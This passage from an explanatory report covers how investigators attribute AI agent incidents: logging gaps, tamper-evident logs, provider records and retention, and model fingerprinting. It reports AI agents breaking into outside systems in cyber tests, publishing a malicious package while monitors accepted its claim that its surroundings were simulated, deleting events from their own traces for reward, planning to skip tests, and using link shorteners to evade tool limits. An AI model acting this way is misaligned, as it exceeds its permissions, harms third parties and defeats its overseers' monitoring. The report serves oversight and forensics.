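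Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they don't count a mistake as decisive if a later component was supposed to catch it. Suppose the approval list in run B did cover deletions, but a typing error kept the rule from matching. The model would still have made the first departure, but Chen and colleagues would call the permission check's failure decisive. Their rule is useful for finding the last missed chance to prevent a failure, but it can hide where the harmful command came from, so a report should give both the first departure and the decisive step. Experts with complete traces also disagree. When the team's annotators first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible component, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

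### Which records bear on which causes

Ezell and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. For each kind of information, they list the types of cause it can help to identify, using their division into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Their table, slightly condensed, is as follows:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
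| Operator prompt | ✓ | | |
| User's prompts; outside information, such as web pages | | ✓ | |
| Logs of scaffold components | ✓ | | |
| Chain of thought; model's responses and actions; times and identifiers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as code | ✓ | | |
| Configuration, such as version, seed and temperature* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Access to the model and system* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
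| Tools: version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state, errors | | ✓ | |

\* Mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

This is a good guide to what to request once there is a suspected cause. It is less useful for choosing between possible causes, because that usually requires two records. For example, outside information has no tick under cognitive errors, but an investigator must check that a line of text was in the agent's context before saying that the agent overlooked it. For EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability, Ezell and colleagues do combine records, asking for the malicious email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the chain of thought and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

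### What logs lose

Even a scaffold that logs diligently can fail to record what the model actually received. Long runs can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many scaffolds replace old history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The transcript on disk may still contain the original messages. An investigator who finds a developer's warning there could conclude that the model ignored it, when the model received only the summary, which may have left the warning out. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists omitted or outdated evidence and constraints among the typical flaws in how scaffolds manage context, and lists snapshots of the context among the repairs for poor logging.

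The chain of thought is often missing or, as with several of the models OpenClaw uses, available only as a summary. A full chain of thought can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But they also cite evidence that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A stated plan to do harm is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one.

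Some agents pass part of a task to a *subagent*, another run of a model with its own context. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a subagent's call to an outside service. The log doesn't show which agent delegated the task or that the subagent chose the tool during the run. To trace an error to its source, an investigator needs the parent agent's identifier on every subagent record, plus the exact instructions the subagent received and the exact result it returned.

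A single tool call can include many actions that the logs don't record separately. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that ran a script of many operations in one call. The agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions that way, and the ordinary logs had one entry per script. The script's text shows which operations the agent requested, but not which ones succeeded.

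To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs the state of the tool and the environment. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording this state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses the tool. They note that screenshots of a browser window may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The state after the incident is also an incomplete record. In one of Theodoro's experiments, later tasks corrected or deleted earlier work, and around 40% of the actions left nothing in the final state.

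The clocks on different machines may disagree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. The authorization server logs an approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the authorization server's clock were five seconds slow, the approval would have come after the delivery, and the email would have broken the rule. But the agent's record also contains the approval's identifier. If that record is genuine, the approval existed when the agent wrote the record, whatever the clocks showed.

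### Tamper-evident logs

An investigator also has to know that nobody changed the records afterwards. A common safeguard is a *hash chain*. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small edit gives a completely different one. Each record $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining two texts. If someone changes record 40 of 100, the stored value $h_{40}$ no longer matches, and correcting it requires recalculating every value from there to $h_{100}$. Whoever controls the log can do exactly that, so the chain offers little protection until another party holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. Zhao's test of a claim that logs are complete and tamper-proof calls for such an outside copy. The cost is small: Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a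 system that checked actions before they ran and kept tamper-evident records. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed had any such protection.

An intact chain does not prove that the records were accurate when the software wrote them. If the faulty scaffold in run A logged only the parsed command, the chain would preserve `dropdb bookings` as the agent's action, but not what the model proposed. An intact chain also does not prove that the log is complete because, as Theodoro writes, "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". Theodoro cites experiments in which agents deleted events from their own traces, sometimes without being asked, when this raised their reward.

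Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions through standard logging software and, in the main experiment, shut down the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds. In all 277 runs that passed the study's integrity checks, the agent's own log gave the wrong number of actions.

Comparing independent logs can show how much is missing. Suppose the scaffold logged 90 actions, the tools' hosts logged 80, and 72 appear in both. The scaffold therefore caught 72 of the hosts' 80, or 90%. If it caught the same share of all actions, its 90 entries imply a total of about

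$$\frac{90 \times 80}{72} = 100.$$

The two logs together contain 98 different actions, so about two are missing from both. This method, called capture-recapture, is one ecologists use to count animals. Theodoro's version, which compared the telemetry logs with the final state of the environment, gave a range that contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. The study excluded another 23 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs.

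The calculation assumes that the logs miss actions independently. When Theodoro simulated outages that lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, the success rate in one environment fell to 56%, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Even a correct estimate gives only the number of missing actions, not what they were. Its main use to an investigator is as a warning that an action missing from the log may still have happened. Zhao similarly notes that one authentic record of a forbidden email disproves the claim that an agent never sent any, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the log captured every email.

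### What standard logging software keeps

Many developers log with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. It records each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, as a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what each span should contain. They require the type of operation and, for model calls, the provider's name. The recorded provider may be wrong because many services offer other companies' models through OpenAI's interface. The conventions also require the name of the requested model if it is available, but they only recommend recording the model that answered, the temperature and the reason the output ended.

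Most of the content an investigator needs is optional to record. The conventions mark the operator prompt, the messages sent to the model, its output, the tool descriptions, and the arguments and results of tool calls as "Opt-In". They recommend against recording instructions, inputs or outputs by default because this content is large and often contains personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* confirms that the default data consist of details such as model names, token counts and durations. For the hotel deletion, these data would show that an agent called a model, that the model requested a tool and that the shell ran briefly without an error, but they would not include the command or the warning.

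As a compromise for live systems, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under stricter access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span. A firm that did this would have records 2 and 3 of the sample trace. It might still miss the parsing fault, because the format stores a tool call as a name with separate arguments. If the logging software filled in those fields after the scaffold had parsed the output, the log would already contain the shortened name. The standard fields for a tool call also don't record who or what approved it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for an agent's name and version, to be filled in when available.

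OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions may change. *Moved*, a notice on the project's site, sends readers to a separate repository for the current version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that by 21 August the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Zhao found that an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent authorization requires tamper-evident audit records, but that the minimum fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient.

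Agent developers often find that the records they need are missing. In their study of scaffold flaws, Chen and colleagues analysed about 57,780 issues, code changes and other development records from 30 popular open-source agents. They found logging and tracing flaws in 29 of the 30, typically traces without the fields needed to connect an outcome to a request, tool call or error. A language model did most of the classification, and people checked samples. The count shows how common the problem is, but some of the flaws may since have been fixed, so it doesn't show how complete these agents' logs are today. It also covers only flaws that left some mark in a project's history, so it can miss absent fields that no developer has needed.

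## What can the provider see that the operator cannot?

Even with perfect logs, an operator sees the model only from outside. In run B of the hotel case, the operator can use the logs to trace the fault to somewhere between the text sent to the provider and the text that came back. That processing took place on the provider's machines or those of a cloud company that hosts the model.

### The provider's records

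Providers commonly return each reply with a *request identifier*, a code unique to that call. If the scaffold saves the code, an investigator can match the operator's record of the call with the provider's. Otherwise, the investigator has to match the records by time and account, which is difficult when an agent makes many calls at once.

The provider may have information about each call that the operator never receives. This can include the full chain of thought where the operator gets a summary, the exact build of the model that answered, and the server and type of chip it ran on. The provider may also have scores from *safety classifiers*, programs that check inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. Because it has the weights, it can also run the model again from a point in the transcript and examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did all of this in September 2026, when it assessed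 four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran without the usual cyber classifiers, so there were no scores from the time. Anthropic later ran its classifiers on the saved text and found that the ones for one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents.

The provider can also compare records across customers. Suppose forty firms with eight different scaffolds find in the same hour that their agents are dropping the ends of names. Each firm would reasonably suspect its own parser, but a provider with all forty sets of records would suspect the layer they share. Anthropic wants this wider view mainly for security. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt,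 hoping one gets past the model's refusals. Traffic patterns can also reveal that someone has stolen a customer's credentials, which matters for attribution because the account holder was then not the one running the agent.

### What the provider lacks

The provider normally gets a tool's result only as part of the next context. If the run ends first, it never gets the result.

In Run A of the hotel case, the parser cut off the end of the database's name, and the shell deleted a live database. The provider's copy contains the model's correct command, `dropdb bookings-test`, followed by the shell's usual empty reply, so the run looks harmless. The provider's records would show that the model was not at fault, but nobody could tell from them alone that the live database was gone.

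The state of the systems around the agent can be just as hard to see. In the cybersecurity tests, the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, knew this until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts.

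The provider also usually cannot tell what a requester intends. A request to break into a server can read the same whether it comes from a security tester with a signed contract or from a thief. The provider has the operator prompt, but any contract would be in the operator's files.

### When the serving layer looks like the model

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem blamed "infrastructure bugs alone", as InfoQ (2025) reported, and described three that overlapped:

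- A routing error connected with the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused errors while the model was producing text. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, broke a step called approximate top-k. This affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

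The top-k step shows how such a fault can pass for a bad decision by the model. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens before it draws one. Suppose that after `dropdb bookings` the model gives 90% to `-test`, 6% to ending the command there, and 4% to everything else. If a fault throws away the most likely token and keeps the rest, the software rescales what is left, and the chance of ending the command becomes

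$$\frac{0.06}{1-0.90} = 0.6.$$

With the same weights, an agent that would have named the live database about one time in seventeen now does so more than half the time. The operator's logs would be identical to those of run B. The procedure in the previous section would place the first departure "in the model", but for the operator that includes the serving layer. To separate the two, someone has to know which server handled the call and run the same context many times on a server that works correctly.

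Agents are especially exposed to these faults because they make many calls. If the router had treated every request independently in that worst hour, a run of 20 calls would have had a 97% chance ($1 - 0.84^{20}$) of meeting the routing error at least once. If it had kept each session on one server, roughly 16% of runs would have met the error on every call and the rest on none. Users comparing their experiences would get very different impressions in the two cases. Anthropic wrote that each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. On September 12, 18 days after the output errors began, Anthropic announced in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the root causes.

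### When the scaffold looks like the model

Very similar complaints arose in spring 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This time the serving layer was sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

| Introduced | Change | What went wrong | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
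| March 26 | Old reasoning deleted when a session had been idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model lost its reasons for earlier steps | April 10 |
| April 16 | Operator prompt told the model to keep its text short | Coding quality fell, by 3% in one evaluation | April 20 |

Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, but it still needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug in the March 26 change. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were not using the same builds as the public.

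One user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match well. Session files like these are good evidence that an agent's behaviour changed and of roughly when, but much weaker evidence of which layer changed.

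All three causes appeared in the requests that reached Anthropic's servers: the effort setting, the instruction to discard older reasoning, and the new text in the operator prompt. The provider has a record of any scaffold fault that changes what the model receives. But requests can look normal even when the scaffold is at fault, because they don't show changes to what the model proposed, such as the parser's in run A.

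### Searching the records

A provider can have a record of an incident without knowing that the incident happened. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. The first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

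The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while it was collecting files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages:

1. A first scan looked through roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%.
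2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the scan works, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed it. The first stage could miss a harmful run with no recognizable address in its transcript, and the second stage depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. When Anthropic tested newer monitors that read the chain of thought, they missed the incident it considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The agent had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that reasoning.

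Better monitoring would have shortened the delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterward. Anthropic has since added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour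 much less severe than the break-ins. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, which makes that judgment hard for outsiders to check.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic could use its transcript to establish that Claude had sent the form, but it needed the police to find out whether anyone had acted on it.

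Anthropic was both the operator and the provider in that test, so the delay did not come from records being split between two companies. Anthropic has since cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

### How long the text survives

Anthropic could go back to January because it had kept its own test transcripts. Customers' records are usually deleted sooner. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required inputs and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. It then deletes the text automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. When a customer uses these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the text stays with the cloud company,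 so an investigator may have to ask that company for it.

For other models, approved customers can still have zero data retention, but the agreements have exceptions. Anthropic may store text where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse or harm, and it keeps the safety classifiers' results. An investigator might learn that a classifier had flagged a call without being able to read the call's text. OpenAI's newest safeguards for eligible business and API customers are meant to work without retained data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

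Thirty days is short compared with how long these incidents went unnoticed. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip on July 18 and no classifier had flagged it, a copy kept for 30 days would have expired on August 17, seven weeks before the police heard about it.

### Who should hold the evidence?

The provider has the best evidence about a model's part in an incident, but it may also be at fault. It decides which transcripts to search, how severe a case is and what to publish. If it says the serving layer was sound, an operator has almost no way to check. To its credit, Anthropic volunteered its incidents and later revised its first account in a way that was less favourable to its own model. But outsiders would probably not have known about most of these cases if it had not disclosed them. Its agreement to give METR access partly addresses this problem.

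Longer retention would help investigators, but there are serious objections to it. An agent's context can contain legal advice, patients' reports or unpublished financial results, and every extra copy could be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many firms, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Some must follow rules about who may see certain information, and adding another company that stores data can require them to notify all their customers and change contracts. Also, very little of the stored text would matter to an investigation. Anthropic's wide search found seven seriously harmful runs in 481 million transcripts, and those were largely its own tests and training runs. Searching customers' traffic the same way would mean going through an enormous number of private conversations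 for perhaps a handful of incidents.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026 for a phased release that autumn, is a compromise that lets a customer keep the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff review the warnings, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack points out, but under their own retention policies.

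This deals with much of the privacy problem and keeps the model's inputs and outputs with the operator's tool logs, so an investigator can compare them. But it also moves the conflict of interest to the operator. An operator whose instructions caused the harm would control the text that could prove it, and the provider might have no copy to defend its model with.

A provider could keep some evidence without keeping the text. For each call, it could store the request identifier, the model build, the server and a fingerprint

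$$f = H(s \,\|\, \text{input} \,\|\, \text{output}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function like the one used in tamper-evident logs and $s$ is a long random value that only the customer keeps. Without $s$, the provider could not test guesses about what a short message had contained. An investigator with the customer's copy could recalculate $f$ and confirm that the text had not changed since the call. The provider would still have the routing and hardware details needed to look for a serving-layer fault, but if the customer had deleted its copy, the fingerprint could not bring the text back.

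## Can investigators establish which model was running?

The provider's records show which build of a model answered each call. An investigator may be unable to get them, though, or may have reason to doubt them, and the model name in the operator's log may only be the name the operator requested. That name can be missing or wrong for several reasons:

- Some agents send different steps to different models, so one trace contains the work of several.
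- Many operators buy access from a company that hosts other developers' models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that such a company can save money by answering with a smaller model than the advertised one, or may divert requests to another version when its servers are busy.
- A provider may change the model behind a name without announcing it.
- The operator may run an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, after somebody has *fine-tuned* it, meaning trained it further on new examples.
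- The victim of an attack sees only what the attacker's agent did. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, cite a campaign in which Unit 42, a threat-intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, identified a DeepSeek model and a scaffold named Hermes Agent. The team had session logs and configuration files that the attacker had exposed by accident, which few victims will have.

Asking the model for its name doesn't settle the matter. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, tested 42 models and found only one that gave its exact version. Several gave the name of another company's model, usually because their training data included that model's outputs. An operator prompt can also supply a false name. Investigators therefore look for a *model fingerprint*, a pattern in outputs or weights that identifies which model produced them. (The hash fingerprints used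 to protect logs identify a text, not a model.)

### Chosen queries and a classifier

LLMmap adapts a technique from network security, in which a scanner sends unusual packets to a computer and recognizes the operating system from the replies. It works in four steps:

1. The designers look for queries whose answers differ greatly between models but little between different uses of one model. The best were questions about who made the model and harmful requests, because models refuse these in characteristic words.
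2. They run each known model in 75 simulated applications, with different operator prompts, sampling settings and ways of supplying documents, and record the replies.
3. They convert each query and reply into a list of numbers and train a small neural network to predict the model's name from these lists.
4. They send the same queries to the unknown application and give its replies to the network.

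LLMmap named the right model about 90% of the time after three queries and 95.3% after eight, in a test using operator prompts that were not in the training data. A second version stores a numerical signature for each model and looks for the nearest one, so a user can add a new model without retraining the network. This version was right 81% of the time on models the network had never trained on.

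Those models are now old, and the applications answered questions rather than carrying out tasks. When a model runs inside an agent, an investigator may see only its tool calls, and the scaffold's instructions affect everything the model writes.

### Comparing samples of output with a reference

If the question is whether an endpoint (the address to which customers send requests) serves the advertised model, the investigator can compare its outputs with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of data came from the same source. An auditor sends the same prompts to both, with the same settings, and collects several completions of each prompt. Let $P$ be the reference model's distribution of completions, $Q$ the endpoint's, and $k(y,y')$ the number of positions at which two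 completions have the same token. For each prompt, the test estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

The first two terms measure how much completions resemble others from the same source, and the third measures how much they resemble completions from the other source. In the hotel case, suppose that after `dropdb bookings` the reference model adds `-test` 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time, while the endpoint adds it 60% of the time and stops 40% of the time. Two reference completions match with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, two from the endpoint with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The discrepancy is therefore $0.82+0.52-2(0.58)=0.18$, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

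Small samples rarely give exactly zero, so the auditor also has to know how large a value chance could produce. The auditor can estimate this by mixing the two sets of completions, splitting them at random many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate and about ten completions per prompt, the test had a median *power*, or detection rate, of 77.4% for watermarking (hiding a statistical signal in the output) and *quantization* (storing weights at lower precision to save memory). It was better at detecting complete replacements, catching every swap between models except some within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

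A difference is not proof that the company used another model. The faulty top-k step described in the previous section would also change the distribution of outputs, although the weights were the right ones. Honest companies also choose different sampling settings and add their own operator prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this by using a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply is. Let $s_t$ be the surprise of the token at position $t$ (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), $H_t$ the average surprise the model's own choices would have there, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. A reply's score is

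$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

The method first picks the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, because a legitimate difference in settings tends to shift the scores of all replies together. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. If the company secretly sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, some of that model's replies should score above 3.

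TokenRhythm tried this on 26 endpoints it had classed as honest and found false-alarm rates of at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a substitute model answering 10% of them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The detection rate there was zero, and it rose only to 7% when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

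*API-TAIL* reports that, under the same calibration, adapted versions of two older tests had zero power to detect 10% substitution. One was Model Equality Testing. The other was the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks whether the endpoint's replies have the ranks one would expect among those of a local copy. A company was comparing its own method with its rivals, but the result is plausible because both older tests look for a change in the overall distribution and 90% of the replies were genuine.

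An audit of this kind tests an endpoint, but investigators usually need to know which model wrote one particular reply. If an endpoint sends a random 10% of its calls to a substitute model, a long audit will probably reach the substitute at least once, but without further evidence the chance that the substitute wrote any particular harmful command is 10%. The company may also have changed its routing between the incident and the audit.

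A recorded random seed would help investigators check a single reply. With the seed, the settings and the weights, they could regenerate the reply and compare it with the saved text almost token by token. *DiFR* (2025) notes that Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test don't use a shared seed and check only whether outputs fit a distribution.

### Identifying the model from an agent's actions

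An agent's actions can help identify the model behind it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a test for coding agents made up of three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One task is to run the code's tests and then fix a bug. In the altered version, the first test run fails with an error message stating that it is safe to retry. LIDAR records whether the agent retries at once, looks for the cause or changes the code. The six runs give 272 measurements, which a statistical model compares with those of known models in the same scaffold.

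The team tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three open-source scaffolds. The table gives the share of cases in which each method named the right model:

| Method | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 45% | 57% | 56% |
| Model Equality Testing, adapted to name a model | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| LIDAR | 91% | 99% | 96% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the true model is one of the 24. In a harder test, LIDAR had references for only 16 models and could answer "unknown". It correctly identified 71% to 76% of the samples from those models, but wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of the samples from unfamiliar models to a model it knew. LLMmap made this mistake with at least 90% of the samples from unfamiliar models.

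In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identify the model from the errors it makes. They ask the agent to copy an awkward string into a tool call. Models divide text into tokens differently, so some garble the string and the tool rejects the call. The kind of error narrows down the model family, and the order in which the agent then tries repairs separates large and small models of the same family. With 50 strings, the method was 96% accurate on six models, five of which had operator prompts telling them to pose as GPT-4o. Using only the first error, it was 67% accurate. The models were old (GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5), and every test used the same scaffold.

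LIDAR and AgentTrace both require the investigator to give the agent new tasks, but sometimes only the old trace is left. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and timing of browser agents on ordinary shopping and research tasks. With 14 models in one scaffold, their classifier reached an F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, of up to 96%. When they trained it on one scaffold and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on traces from both raised the score to between 74% and 81%. An investigator who doesn't know the scaffold would therefore need reference traces from every likely scaffold.

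When an attacker runs the agent, investigators cannot get even its trace. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services, or *honeypots*, that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords. To get it, the agent has to name its model in what looks like a routine connection form and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. The system accepts the first plausible name that is not on a list of common false ones. If there is none, it compares the documents with writing samples from known models.

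Across the experiments, agents gave 16,925 model names, of which 7,854 were for a different model from the one running. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, though it is a retired model that was not tested. The combined method was still right 90% to 92% of the time on the two decoys that collected writing. On those decoys, the writing alone identified the model in only 45% and 54% of runs, even when the classifier had trained on the same scaffolds and tasks.

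Another decoy identifies the scaffold. Its log contains three credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent hides the middle of some of them before the model reads them, OpenClaw hides others, and OpenCode and Claude Code hide none, so the credential the agent later tries to use is a clue to the scaffold. The decoy also keeps a request waiting for 150 seconds, which can reveal how long the scaffold waits before giving up. Rules based on these and similar signs picked the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. These methods require the decoys to be in place before the attack, and ordinary server logs contain much less of an agent's writing.

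### Comparing weights or activations

An investigator who has the model's files, for example from an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, can start by hashing them. If the hashes match those of a published release, the weights are identical and no statistical test is needed. An altered copy is harder to identify, because fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, and a thief can rearrange them so that they look completely different while the model behaves exactly as before.

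HuRef, a method from 2023, compares quantities that survive such rearrangement. A language model decides how strongly each token should draw on the others by using two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which affect the result only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Somebody can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $C$ and $W_K$ by $(C^{-1})^\top$, which changes every entry in both, but the product is unaffected:

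$$(W_QC)\big(W_K(C^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = W_QCC^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top.$$

HuRef computes several products of this kind for the suspect model and the possible original. Fine-tuning changes these products relatively little, whereas they differ greatly between models that separate teams trained from scratch.

REEF, from 2024, compares *activations*, the numbers inside a model while it processes text. The investigator gives both models the same texts and records the activations of a chosen layer in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's average, the investigator can calculate their similarity, in its simplest form, as

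$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling either set of activations does not change it. The two models can have different numbers of columns, so the method still works if somebody has cut parts out of the copy.

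Both methods are good at showing that one model descends from another. An incident investigator needs more than that, because a harmless original and a copy fine-tuned to ignore safety rules will look closely related.

### Fingerprints planted in training

A developer can also prepare for identification before releasing a model. In Instructional Fingerprinting, a 2024 method that Pasquini and colleagues summarize, the owner trains the model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase. Later, the owner sends the phrase to a suspect service and checks for the reply. If an unrelated model would almost never produce that reply, a single match is very strong evidence.

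The planted behaviour has to survive whatever later users do to the model. *CTCC* (2025) lists fine-tuning, merging with other models, removing neurons, and filtering out suspicious inputs. In tests reported in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted fingerprints remained effective after quantization, and most models kept theirs after fine-tuning on two unrelated datasets.

In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately erased planted fingerprints with fewer than 1,000 training samples while maintaining the models' performance. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a way to look for planted fingerprints without retraining. Given only the marker that opens a text, a model may produce memorized material, which can expose the planted reply. Because fingerprints can be removed, a missing one is weak evidence that a model came from somewhere else.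 A match doesn't show who was running the model, since every copy of a release contains the same fingerprint.

### How much does a positive result prove?

The probability that a flagged endpoint is running a substitute model depends on how common substitutes are, as well as on the test's accuracy. Suppose a test flags 95% of endpoints with a substitute and 1% of genuine ones. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints have a substitute, the test flags on average 95 of those and 9 of the 900 genuine ones, so a flagged endpoint has a substitute with probability $95/104$, or about 91%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a substitute, it flags on average 9.5 of those and 9.9 of the 990 genuine ones, and the probability falls to $9.5/19.4$, or about 49%.

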